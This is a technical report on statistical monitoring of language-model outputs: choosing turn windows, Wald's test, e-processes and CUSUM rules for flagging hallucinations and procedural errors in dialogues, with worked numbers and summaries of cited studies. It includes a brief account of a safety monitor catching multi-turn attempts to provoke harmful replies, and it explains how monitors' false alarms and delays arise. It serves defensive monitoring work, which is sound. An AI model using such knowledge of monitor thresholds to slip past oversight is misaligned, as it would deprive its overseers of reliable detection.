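To see which column applies, suppose a 200-token reply costs $0.0002. If a false alarm wastes $1 of a reviewer's time, a turn costs 0.0002 times as much as a false alarm, and the best window at a 10% base rate is still 19 turns. If a false alarm only triggers a $0.02 automatic search, the ratio is 0.01 and the best window is 14 turns. When people review the flags, the time they spend on correct answers will usually limit K long before the cost of compute does.

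The result of 3 turns at a 1% base rate assumes that the operator keeps the threshold fixed. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered g to 0.08 and h to 0.001. Ignoring compute, the best window would then be 26 turns, with a loss of 0.037 instead of 0.091. For rare hallucinations, requiring a larger swing could therefore be much better than watching for fewer turns. The operator can learn only from validation data whether real scores allow such a favorable trade, so they should search over K and the threshold together.

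The same loss works with a measured curve. In the invented results used earlier to illustrate the AUROC curve, sensitivity was fixed at 80%, while specificity was 0.55 at 10 turns and 0.60 at both 15 and 20. Fixing sensitivity makes the cost of misses the same for every K, so more turns are worth buying only if

(1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × gain in specificity > compute per turn × number of added turns

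At a 10% base rate, going from 10 turns to 15 reduces false alarms by 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, but adds 0.050 in compute at 0.01 per turn, so 10 turns is slightly better. If compute isn't counted, 15 turns is better than 10, and 20 is no better than 15.

These more realistic figures also make testing harder to justify. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, even free testing is better than no testing only if the base rate is above 4.8%. Below that, reviewing false alarms costs more than catching the errors saves. For a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, using such a detector would be worse than not testing, whatever the value of K.

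### A procedure for choosing K

1. **Set the costs in one unit.** Estimate what a missed hallucination, a false alarm and an extra turn cost. Use real token counts for the turn, including any deliberation, and check whether the serving software reuses prefixes. If somebody waits for the verdict, add a cost for the delay.

2. **Measure the base rate on the system's own questions.** Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates vary with the model's capability, the position of the turn, the amount of reasoning and the type of data, so a published benchmark is a poor substitute. The base rate needs a random sample of answers. Sensitivity and specificity don't, so the validation set can contain extra hallucinated answers, and the formula restores the true proportions.

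3. **Fix the sensitivity needed.** Some applications have a minimum that the cost estimates shouldn't override. In the two-rate model, catching 80% of hallucinated answers takes 10 turns, 90% takes 15 and 95% takes 19. With a 10% base rate and a cost of 0.01 per turn, a requirement of 95% would move the choice from 14 turns to 19 and raise the loss from 0.361 to 0.392.

4. **Test the policies that need no continuation.** Calculate the loss for a one-pass detector, for flagging nothing and for flagging everything. Renault and colleagues similarly recommend comparing any early classifier with two naive baselines, deciding at the first opportunity and waiting until the end. Flagging everything is easy to forget. At the 10% base rate in the example it costs 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 for no testing.

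5. **Choose K and the threshold on validation data, separately for each domain.** Cut long dialogues at each K, calculate the loss at several thresholds, and keep the cheapest combination that meets the sensitivity requirement. If two windows differ by less than the uncertainty in their losses, take the shorter. An average over domains can hide a failure in one of them. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes a detector based on whether one text logically supports another. Its AUROC was 0.62 on scientific questions but 0.41, worse than chance, on open-domain ones. No choice of K would make such a detector useful in the second domain unless the later turns changed its ranking.

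6. **Keep later turns out of the shorter windows.** Renault and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers rescale each time series by its own mean and spread before cutting it short. The early part then contains information about measurements that haven't happened yet. The same would happen if an operator standardized a dialogue's scores over all 50 turns and then cut it at 10. Any rescaling has to use only the turns inside the window, or fixed values from the training data.

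7. **Repeat the measurement when the model, the prompts or the probe change.** Stable averages are not enough to skip this step. Deng and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that other developers had trained further to stay coherent over many turns. SpikeScore's average AUROC barely moved, from 0.747 to 0.749, but it rose by 0.04 on Belebele and fell by 0.03 on CoQA and SVAMP. An operator who handled only arithmetic questions would have seen a decline that the average concealed. A new set of prompts can also move the swings to later turns, and a new probe can change the scale of every score, so the old threshold may no longer fit even if 20 turns is still the right length.

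## Stopping early when the evidence is sufficient

Because SpikeScore is a running maximum, a system can flag an answer as soon as the score reaches the threshold and skip the remaining turns in the window without changing the verdict.

The two-rate model gives a rough estimate of how many turns early stopping saves. It assumes a large swing on 15% of turns after a hallucinated answer and on 1% after a correct one. With a swing rate of p and a cap of K turns, the average number of turns is (1 − (1 − p)^K) / p. With a cap of 20, that is 6.4 turns for hallucinated answers and 18.2 for correct ones. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, the overall average is 17.0 turns, 15% below the cap. If only 1% are hallucinated, the reduction is less than 10%, because almost all answers are correct and the average for correct answers is close to the cap.

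Stopping early also works for any rule whose result later turns can't reverse, such as flagging an answer after two swings. It doesn't work for the mean or the coefficient of variation, which can cross a threshold and then fall back. Stopping early also leaves the final SpikeScore unknown, which matters if reviewers start with the highest scores.

Correct answers can't be cleared early in the same way, because a swing at turn 16 could still cross the threshold even if the first 15 turns were steady. To do so, the operator has to accept some risk of missing late evidence and decide how many steady turns are enough.

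### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. After each observation, it compares how well two hypotheses explain everything seen so far. Here the hypotheses are that the answer is hallucinated, with swings on 15% of turns, and that it is correct, with swings on 1%. A running total starts at 0 and changes after every turn:

- A swing adds ln(0.15 / 0.01) = 2.71.
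- A quiet turn adds ln(0.85 / 0.99) = −0.152.

This total is the log-likelihood ratio. The system flags the answer if the total reaches an upper boundary, clears it if the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise generates another turn. If α is the share of correct answers that the operator is willing to flag and β the share of hallucinated answers that the operator is willing to clear, the boundaries are

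upper = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the likelihood ratio has to reach 18 to flag an answer or fall to 0.105 to clear it. *ConSol* (2025), which applies Wald's test to repeated samples from a language model, works through the same numbers. On the log scale, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25.

Fifteen quiet turns bring the total to −2.29 and clear the answer. A single swing adds only 2.71, which isn't enough to flag an answer even on the first turn, so one late swing won't flag a correct answer. A second swing will, if no more than 16 quiet turns have passed.

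An answer with one swing would need 33 quiet turns to be cleared, so with a cap of 20 turns it ends undecided. The system can then clear the answer if the total is negative and flag it if the total is positive. The total is −0.19 with one swing and 19 quiet turns, and positive with two swings.

The table compares this capped version of Wald's test with the simpler rules. All the figures come from the two-rate model with a cap of 20 turns.

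| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average turns, hallucinated | Average turns, correct | Average turns at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first swing | 96% | 82% | 6.4 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| Stop at the second swing | 82% | 98% | 11.9 | 19.9 | 19.1 |
| Wald's test | 81% | 98% | 11.5 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Wald's test is almost as accurate as waiting for two swings but uses about four fewer turns, nearly all of them saved on correct answers. Its false-alarm rate is 1.6%, well below the planned 5%, because the second swing usually takes the total far past the boundary. Its miss rate is 19%, above the planned 10%, because answers still undecided at the cap are not flagged. Flagging them would cut misses to 9% but raise false alarms to 14%, so the verdict at the cap affects the error rates as much as the boundaries do.

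The test is most useful when hallucinations are rare and false alarms would otherwise overwhelm the reviewers. With the losses from the previous section (10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm), a 1% base rate and no penalty for compute, its average loss is 0.035, compared with 0.091 for the best fixed window that flags on one swing. At a 10% base rate and a penalty of 0.01 per turn, its loss is 0.356, slightly worse than the 0.345 from stopping at the first swing with a cap of 14 turns.

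The test's main theoretical advantage, which *ConSol* also states, is that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. This holds when the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, but the turns of a dialogue meet neither condition.

### Checking after every turn

Wald's boundaries account for checking after every turn, but most thresholds don't. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the swing size that only 5% of correct answers exceed at any one turn, then applies it at every turn. If the checks were independent, a correct answer would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of triggering at least one false alarm over 20 turns.

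The Šidák correction makes each check stricter. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% over 20 independent checks, each check uses a significance level of 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use this correction in one of their rules but acknowledge that their checks aren't independent. When checks tend to agree, the correction is too strict, and the checks miss errors they could have caught. The correction also requires knowing the maximum number of checks in advance.

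E-processes avoid both problems. An e-process is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each turn that the answer is hallucinated. If the answer is correct, the bets must have no expected gain. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the likelihood ratio is one such process. In the example, a swing multiplies the wealth by 15 and a quiet turn multiplies it by 0.859. For a correct answer, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 15 + 0.99 × 0.859, which is exactly 1 before rounding.

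Under Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α if the answer is correct. For example, if α is 5%, the threshold is 20 units. If a gambler who stops at 20 units got there with probability p, the average final wealth would be at least 20p. That average can't exceed the initial 1 unit, so p is at most 5%. The limit holds however often the system checks, whenever it stops and however long the dialogue runs.

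Each bet only has to be fair or unfavorable given everything that has happened so far, so the turns don't have to be independent. In the example, a correct conversation must have at most a 1% chance of a swing on the next turn, whatever its history.

When the rates are known, this protection requires few extra turns. Ville's inequality sets the flagging threshold at 20 instead of Wald's 18. To clear answers, the system needs a second e-process that bets the other way, with a threshold of 1/β = 10. The system then clears an answer after 16 quiet turns instead of 15.

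Polson and colleagues also show that the average time to reach a high threshold is roughly the threshold's logarithm divided by the average log evidence per turn. In the example, a hallucinated answer averages 0.277 per turn, so reaching a threshold of 20 takes about 11 turns by this estimate. The true figure is higher because the evidence arrives in large jumps, and it takes at least two jumps to raise a flag.

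If the operator doesn't know the swing rate of hallucinated answers, stopping takes more turns. The operator can run two e-processes that assume different rates and average their wealth, and the average is still a valid e-process. If one assumption is right, the average is at least half of that process's wealth, so the delay is about ln 2 / 0.277, or 2.5 turns. But the operator still needs a reliable upper limit on the swing rate of correct answers, which is much harder to guarantee in a dialogue.

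### What stopping rules save on language models

Researchers have recently applied these tests to language models in two ways. Some draw independent answers to the same question. Others follow a single sequence in which each step builds on the earlier ones, and only this approach resembles an induced continuation.

In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) use independent samples to choose an answer. They keep a separate e-process for each distinct answer and stop when one certifies that the model would give that answer more than half the time. Most of their experiments also include Wald's test, which they treat as a heuristic because they estimate its rates from the same samples and the leading answer can change.

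On 500 competition mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Maximum samples | Average samples, Wald's test | Average samples, e-processes | Accuracy, Wald's test | Accuracy, e-processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 13.2 | 15.6 | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 18.1 | 196.1 | 76.4% | 78.0% |

With the lower cap, the formal guarantee takes only 2.4 extra samples. With the higher cap, it takes almost eleven times as many samples as Wald's test, mainly because of the undecided problems. The e-processes certified an answer for 65.2% of problems, after an average of 27.5 samples. The other 34.8% ran to the cap of 512 samples and account for about nine-tenths of the total. A dialogue detector without a low cap could likewise use most of its turns on answers whose evidence never becomes clear.

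The certificate also says nothing about truth. If a model gives the same false answer almost every time, the test will certify it quickly.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) also draws independent samples but tests the hallucination rate itself. An automatic verifier marks each sample as valid or not. The system answers if it can certify that the rate is below a limit, and abstains if the rate is above the limit or still unclear after 40 samples. Mohandas reports that, with a limit of 40%, the system used an average of 9.3 samples to accept easy questions and 6.1 to reject hard ones.

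Those figures don't agree with the paper's formula. At the stated 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 17 samples to accept a question, even if all are valid, and at least 7 to reject one, even if all are invalid. The design is still reasonable, but the reported savings aren't reliable evidence.

The remaining studies all follow dependent sequences. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) try to stop a model's written reasoning when continuing is unlikely to help. They split the reasoning into chunks, ask for a provisional answer after each chunk and count how many times in a row the answer has stayed the same. The system commits to the current answer if one e-process accumulates enough evidence that this stability is above its recent trend, and gives up if another accumulates enough evidence that stability is falling.

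Complete reasoning gave an average accuracy of 72.6% across three models and four sets of mathematics problems. With only the first e-process, the average was 69.0% when token use was limited to 80% of the full amount, and 56.7% when it was limited to 50%. The method needs no calibration data, but its guarantee covers only changes in the stability signal. It doesn't limit the chance that a committed answer is wrong, so a model that quickly settles on an error can still pass.

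Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, monitor an answer token by token. They compare the probabilities from the full model with those from a weakened copy, and stop when the accumulated difference suggests the answer contains enough information. Across six benchmarks, their method used 19% to 23% fewer tokens per certified answer than a simpler e-process, with 12% computational overhead.

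"Enough information" here means that the final answer had settled, not that it was right. Even with a separate correctness check, 10.9% of stopped answers were wrong. The guarantee also depends on cautious estimates of the signal's mean and variance. On arithmetic problems, adding the default safety margins to these estimates lowered the rate of stopping too soon from 12.4% to 8.3%, below the 10% target.

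Xie and colleagues try to detect when a model should stop reasoning because the question can't be answered. They count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the model's reasoning and check their density every 250 tokens. Their Maxwise rule finds the highest density in each complete reasoning trace on answerable questions, then sets the stopping threshold at a high quantile of those maximums.

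The stopping rule was calibrated on one set of school arithmetic problems and tested with 12 models on four other sets. It wrongly stopped 2.6% to 5.5% of answerable questions. It caught 49% to 75% of unanswerable questions and saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on them. When a similar calibration was applied to the length of the reasoning instead, the share of answerable questions wrongly stopped varied from 0.6% to 20.7% across the four sets. A properly calibrated threshold can therefore still fail on new questions if their correct answers behave differently from those in the calibration set.

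*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents, which carry out a series of actions or reasoning steps. After each step, another model scores the work so far. *E-valuator* trains a classifier for each step number to estimate how much more likely those scores are on a failed run than on a successful one. Because this ratio is only an estimate, Ville's threshold doesn't reliably limit false alarms. On one question-answering dataset with a 40% false-alarm limit, a version of Ville's threshold had a rate of 41%, while a threshold calibrated on complete successful runs kept the rate at 31%.

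On competition mathematics, early stopping kept 86% of the original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. This is a weak result, since skipping 16% of the problems at random would save a similar share of tokens and keep about 84% of the accuracy. Results were more encouraging on the best dataset, where early stopping kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a dialogue. People tried to provoke a model into harmful replies over several turns, and a safety classifier scored the conversation after each turn. The monitor raised an alarm the first time the safety score fell below a fixed threshold, which is equivalent to applying a threshold to the running maximum of risk. This rule kept false alarms under the chosen limit and raised alarms earlier than two versions of E-valuator, though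 one of those versions caught more harmful conversations.

The two studies disagree about how much the more complex method helps. Sadhuka and colleagues found that it rejected failed mathematics runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Schirmer and colleagues found that the fixed threshold was faster, but they measured delay only on runs that a monitor caught, which penalizes a monitor that also catches difficult cases late. The studies also used different scoring models. The results suggest trying a calibrated running maximum first and adding a more complex rule only if it saves turns on the operator's own dialogues.

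None of these savings transfer directly to SpikeScore. Deng and colleagues always generated the full window, and the other studies applied early stopping to reasoning, actions or harmful conversations, not to follow-up turns about a completed answer.

### Where the assumptions fail

The first problem is that neighboring second-order differences share two of their three turn scores. If the noise in the turn scores is independent, neighboring differences have a correlation of −2/3, so a large positive one tends to be next to a large negative one. Both count as swings, so Wald's test would count a single odd reply as two or more pieces of evidence and flag the answer almost immediately. As with the two-swing rule, the operator should count adjacent swings as one episode, although this doesn't make the episodes independent.

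Late drift is a more serious problem. If a conversation that began with a correct answer behaves like a hallucinated one after its first slip, the gambler's wealth then nearly triples on an average turn, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The next table shows how often the capped Wald's test from the example would flag correct answers under different assumptions.

| Behavior of conversations that begin with a correct answer | False alarms |
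|---|---|
| Independent swings on 1% of turns, as assumed | 1.6% |
| One answer in five swings on 5% of turns, the rest never | 5.1% |
| Independent swings on 3% of turns | 11.4% |
| Swings on 1% of turns until the first, then on 15% | 11.5% |
| Swings on 1% of turns, but each odd reply counts as two swings | 14.0% |

In the second row, swings are on average no more common than assumed, but they cluster in the same conversations, which more than triples the false alarms. Checking the average swing rate is therefore not enough.

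The rates also change with the turn number. A second-order difference can't be computed until the third reply, so quiet turns before then are no evidence that an answer is correct. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues found that the largest swing most often came between turns 4 and 7. If that pattern is stronger for hallucinated answers, a quiet turn 5 is better evidence of a correct answer than a quiet turn 15. Stronger prompts and a less accurate probe could also change the rates.

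Using separate rates for each turn would correct part of this. If g_k is the chance of a swing at turn k after a hallucinated answer and h_k is the chance after a correct one, a swing adds ln(g_k / h_k) and a quiet turn adds ln((1 − g_k) / (1 − h_k)). But a cap of 20 turns would require estimating almost 40 rates, many from only a handful of swings. Even accurate rates wouldn't show how an early swing changes the chance of a later one.

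### Calibrating the rule on complete dialogues

The operator can avoid modeling these dependencies by treating each complete dialogue as one observation. The Maxwise rule and the E-valuator threshold both take this approach, which works with any running total, including a log-likelihood ratio based on the wrong rates.

The flagging threshold comes from dialogues that began with correct answers, as when recalibrating SpikeScore for a given K. The operator runs each dialogue to the cap and records the highest value that the total ever reaches. With n dialogues and a false-alarm limit of α, the flagging threshold is the kth smallest of these maximums, where

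k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 200 dialogues and a 5% limit, k is 191. If a new dialogue comes from the same population as the calibration set, the chance that its total ever exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. Turns within a dialogue can depend on each other in any way, since each dialogue contributes only one number.

This limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could give a higher rate. Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, the operator would use the 196th smallest of the 200 maximums instead of the 191st. At this confidence level, a 5% limit requires at least 59 correct dialogues.

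To set the rule for clearing answers, the operator next replays stored dialogues that began with hallucinated answers and tries different lower boundaries. A sensible choice is the boundary that saves the most turns while losing no more than, say, 2% of the hallucinated answers that the full window would have flagged. The rule could be as simple as clearing any answer with no sizable swing by turn 12. Clearing an answer early only removes later chances to flag it, so it can't create a false alarm, and the first threshold remains valid.

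As with the choice of K, the final estimates of sensitivity, specificity and average turns should then come from a separate set of dialogues. The calibration dialogues should match the intended use in subject, model and prompt schedule. In live use, the operator can run a random 2% of dialogues to the cap regardless of the rule, to see which hallucinations early clearing misses and whether correct answers have started to swing more often.

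The cap on turns should stay in place even with a good stopping rule. It limits the compute used on undecided answers and how long correct conversations have to drift. The threshold is also calibrated only up to the cap, so testing it over 20 turns doesn't show how likely a false alarm is at turn 30.

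## Watching a live conversation where an error may begin at any turn

In a live conversation, an error can begin at any turn, so a window that starts at turn 1 becomes less useful as the conversation goes on. Suppose a monitor averages all the turn scores so far and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5. Accurate replies score 0.2 and false ones score 0.8. If the error begins at turn 6, the average reaches 0.5 after five false replies. If it begins at turn 41, that takes 40 false replies, because the 40 accurate replies before them keep the average low.

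Late drift causes false alarms when a detector is judging the answer at turn 1, but a live monitor should catch it. SpikeScore is not ideal for this, because an error that the model keeps repeating is a lasting change, which SpikeScore weights only about half as much as a reversal.

### Three ways to add up the evidence

Suppose a checker flags 1 in 15 replies before an error begins and 8 in 15 afterward. A flag is then eight times as likely after the error begins as before it, and an unflagged reply is half as likely. Wald's test measures evidence with log-likelihood ratios. In base 2, a flag adds 3 bits of evidence for an error, and an unflagged reply subtracts 1 bit.

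A growing window adds up the evidence from every turn since the first. A sliding window adds up only the last w turns, which *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) recommends when the distant past should have little influence on the decision. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no fixed length. It adds the evidence from each new turn but returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

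C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), with C(0) = 0

Here ℓ(t) is the evidence from turn t, and the monitor raises an alarm when C(t) reaches a threshold b. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this rule in 1954 for industrial quality control.

The next table shows six turns of an invented conversation. The first 40 turns contained no errors but had two flags, both long before turn 40, so the growing sum is at −32 and the CUSUM is at 0. The error begins at turn 42.

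| Turn | Flagged | Evidence | Growing sum | Sum of last 5 turns | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | No | −1 | −33 | −5 | 0 |
| 42 | Yes | +3 | −30 | −1 | 3 |
| 43 | No | −1 | −31 | −1 | 2 |
| 44 | Yes | +3 | −28 | 3 | 5 |
| 45 | No | −1 | −29 | 3 | 4 |
| 46 | Yes | +3 | −26 | 7 | 7 |

At turn 41, the CUSUM would fall to −1, but it cannot go below 0, so it stays there. The flag at turn 42 raises it to 3, the unflagged reply lowers it to 2, and the next flag raises it to 5. With a threshold of 7, both the CUSUM and the sliding window raise an alarm at turn 46, four turns after the error began. The growing sum is still 33 points below its threshold, and would take about 29 more turns on average to reach it. Because the CUSUM was last at 0 at turn 41, a reviewer would know to start reading at turn 42.

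The sliding window did well here because its length suited the error. At turn 46, a window of 3 turns would have a sum of 5 and a window of 10 a sum of only 2. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows the same weakness in simulations. A window of 50 observations quickly detected a large shift in the mean but missed a shift one-fifth as large. A longer window would have caught the small shift but reacted more slowly to the large one. The growing sum performed poorly when the shift came only after thousands of observations.

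The growing sum handles early errors better than late ones. *Page's Sequential Procedure for Change-Point Detection in Time Series Regression* (2013) found little difference between the growing sum and Page's method when the change came right at the start of monitoring, but Page's method was faster for later changes. (Statisticians often call the growing sum the "ordinary CUSUM", so a method called CUSUM may or may not reset.) Kirch and Stoehr (2019), in *Sequential change point tests based on U-statistics*, left the plain sliding window out of their comparison because earlier work had found that it misses many changes, although it detects the others very quickly.

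A CUSUM can also be slow to detect an error that differs from the kind its evidence values were chosen for. In the example, the total tends to rise only if the checker flags more than a quarter of replies. If a subtler error raised the flag rate from 1 in 15 to 1 in 5, the total would keep falling back to zero. With a threshold of 7, the CUSUM would take about 37 turns on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 5 for the error it was designed for.

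The CUSUM also assumes that the error lasts. If the model makes one false statement at turn 42 and every later reply is sound, the CUSUM will probably rise to 3 and fall back to 0. Judging each reply alone works better for such errors. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note that a threshold on the latest observation gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. An operator could use both rules, with a high threshold for single replies and a CUSUM for errors that persist.

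### Run length, delay and Lorden's bound

Two averages describe how well such a monitor works. The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of turns before the monitor raises an alarm if no error ever begins. The expected detection delay is the average number of turns from the first wrong reply to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both averages.

In the example, the evidence averages −0.73 per turn before an error, which keeps the CUSUM near zero, and +1.13 per turn afterwards, which makes it climb. With a threshold of 7, the run length is 646 turns and the delay is 5.3 turns. Raising the threshold to 10 increases them to 4,701 and 7.8 turns, so false alarms become about seven times rarer while the delay grows by only 2.5 turns. These figures assume that flags are independent and that the CUSUM is at zero when the error begins, which is the worst case for delay.

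Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how short the worst-case delay can be for a given run length:

delay ≥ ln(run length) / D

The run length is the average number of turns between false alarms that the operator requires. The formula uses its logarithm because each added unit of evidence makes false alarms rarer by a constant factor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores after an error begins and the scores before it, which is the average evidence per turn once the error has begun. If sound and wrong replies get almost the same scores, D is close to zero and detection is slow under any rule.

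In the example, D is 1.13 bits, or 0.79 in natural units. For a run length of 646 turns, the formula gives 6.47 / 0.79, or about 8.2 turns. The CUSUM's actual delay of 5.3 turns is below this lower bound because Lorden's result holds in the limit of very long run lengths. At ordinary run lengths, the formula can be off by several turns. It is still useful for comparing scores, since doubling D would roughly halve the delay.

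### Measuring the delay in tokens

Itkin applied this theory to 2,700 model-written answers from RAGTruth. Human annotators had marked at least one hallucination in 943 of them. For each token, the detectors used 33 features, including the model's log-probabilities and measures of whether one text supports another. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at about 3.5. With a run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives ln(100) / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

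The actual detectors were much slower. The table gives their results at that run length.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

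Itkin treats the recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, as a CUSUM that has learned its own evidence values. It was the fastest detector but caught the fewest onsets. The delay column covers only the onsets a detector caught, so a detector can look fast by missing the difficult ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The nonlinear classifier, which caught 40% of onsets, might well be more useful than the recurrent network.

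Most of the gain in speed came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with the nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to it saved another 4.5. The recurrent network's score supplied only 0.78 units of evidence per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. With that score, the theory predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the observed average of 11.5. Itkin calls this gap a finite-horizon effect, because the theory describes detection over long stretches and the alarm comes too soon for the formula to be accurate. A typical hallucinated passage in this data is also about 11.5 tokens long, so it will often have ended before the alarm.

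The false-alarm setting was lenient as well. Answers were about 120 tokens long, so a run length of 100 tokens allows roughly one false alarm per clean answer, and it would allow about two in a 200-token chat reply. Even at this setting, only one detector caught more than a third of the onsets.

The recursion, the trade-off between run length and delay, and the need to count misses all apply to turns as well as tokens, and the priority on better scores probably does too. The numbers don't carry over, because a delay of 11 tokens usually ends within the same reply, which is a delay of zero turns. A score for a complete reply also combines evidence from many tokens, so its divergence has to be measured separately. Itkin covers only the first hallucination in single answers from one dataset, so it can't show how errors are spaced across a conversation or how they persist.

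### Measuring the error in turns

Burdisso and colleagues use the dialogue turn as their unit. To build *DialFork*, they had one copy of a language model play a service agent and another play the customer, which produced 2,134 dialogues that followed a written procedure. They then reran each dialogue 16 times with an instruction that made the agent depart from the procedure at a chosen point, bringing the total to 36,278 dialogues.

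These are procedural errors, so every statement in the dialogue could still be true. In one example, the agent announces that an apartment viewing is booked before asking which apartment the customer wants to see. In others, the agent pursues a different goal, switches to another task or keeps asking the customer to confirm every detail. A detector that has learned the usual order of steps would catch the premature booking but could easily miss a false date given at the right step.

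The streaming detectors sort each turn into a group of similar utterances and learn from error-free dialogues which groups normally follow which. One of them raises an alarm at the first turn that is too improbable given the two before it. On average, its alarms were 1.98 turns away from where the error began. It flagged 94% of the dialogues with errors, but also 12.5% of the error-free ones.

*DialFork* counts the customer's message and the agent's reply as separate turns, so two of its turns equal about one turn in this report. The figure of 1.98 is a distance in either direction, so an alarm two turns early counts the same as one two turns late. The 94% also includes early alarms. The distance varied with the kind of error, from 0.9 turns when the agent pursued a different goal to 4.1 when it followed an extra rule, such as confirming everything.

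More context did not reliably improve detection. Increasing the number of turns in each comparison from 2 to 3, 6 and 10 raised false alarms from 8% of sound dialogues to 12%, 20% and 25%. The detected start of the error was closest to the true start with 3 or 6 turns. Exact sequences become rarer as context grows, so the detector is more likely to treat an unusual but sound conversation as faulty.

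Language models often misplace the first error even when they can read the whole conversation, and a live monitor has to find it without seeing later turns. Five models that read each complete dialogue, without the written procedure, were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns on average. Qiu and colleagues gave models complete records of agents at work and asked for the earliest hallucinated step. The best model found it in 76% of the faulty English records, and the best model on the faulty Chinese records found it in 68%.

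### False alarms per turn and per conversation

A low false-alarm rate per turn can produce a high rate per conversation. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18% over 20 turns and 63% over 100.

The sound dialogues in *DialFork* averaged 15.5 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 12.5% per dialogue works out to about 0.9% per turn. At that rate, the same detector would raise a false alarm in about 40% of conversations lasting 60 such turns. A rate per conversation is therefore meaningful only if the length of the conversations is also given.

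Itkin makes the same point about tokens. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean 120-token answers, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token, roughly a hundred times stricter than the study's setting.

Calibration on complete conversations avoids the conversion, because the operator controls the per-conversation rate directly. Burdisso and colleagues set thresholds this way, so that about 5% of the sound training dialogues would raise an alarm. On new dialogues, the main detectors raised alarms on 12% to 16%, probably because they had learned the normal order of steps from the training dialogues, which therefore looked more normal than new ones. The operator should set the threshold on sound conversations that were not used in training. The false alarm rate also depended heavily on the encoder, the software that converts text to numbers. It was between 3% and 9% with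 one encoder and between 43% and 46% with another.

### Choosing the window and the threshold

The manual for the statistics software SAS describes a standard way to design a CUSUM, which is to choose its settings from two desired run lengths, a long one when nothing has changed and a short one after a change. In a chat service, the first follows from the number of false alarms that reviewers can handle each day:

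required run length = turns per day / tolerated false alarms per day

Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations a day with 20 turns each, or 20,000 turns. If reviewers can handle 25 false alarms a day, the run length must be at least 800 turns. The operator also wants an average delay of no more than 6 turns. With the checker from the earlier example, the options are:

| Alarm rule | Run length in turns | False alarms per day | Average delay in turns |
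|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged reply | 15 | 1,333 | 0.9 |
| 3 flags in the last 7 turns | 345 | 58 | 4.8 |
| 3 flags in the last 5 turns | 723 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 3 flags in the last 4 turns | 1,321 | 15 | 6.8 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 95 | 210 | 3.0 |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 | 646 | 31 | 5.3 |
| **CUSUM, threshold 8** | **1,040** | **19** | **5.8** |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 4,701 | 4 | 7.8 |

Only the CUSUM with a threshold of 8 meets both limits. No sliding window of any length meets them with this checker, although a window of 5 turns comes close. The daily figures slightly overstate the false alarms because the sum starts from zero in each new conversation.

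A sensible starting length for a sliding window covers the turn on which the error begins and the tolerated delay after it, which is 7 turns here. A longer window would still contain sound replies when the alarm is due. The operator then raises the required number of flags, or shortens the window, until the false alarms are within the limit. For a CUSUM, a safe starting threshold is the logarithm of the required run length, in the same units as the evidence. This is 9.6 bits for 800 turns, but the table shows that 8 bits is enough. The operator should therefore test lower thresholds on sound conversations.

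If the operator required a delay of 3 turns, no threshold would keep false alarms low enough for these reviewers. The CUSUM would have to use a threshold of 4, which produces 210 false alarms a day. With a better checker that flagged 1 in 31 sound replies instead of 1 in 15 and still flagged about half of the wrong ones, a CUSUM with the same delay would raise 71 false alarms a day, which is still too many.

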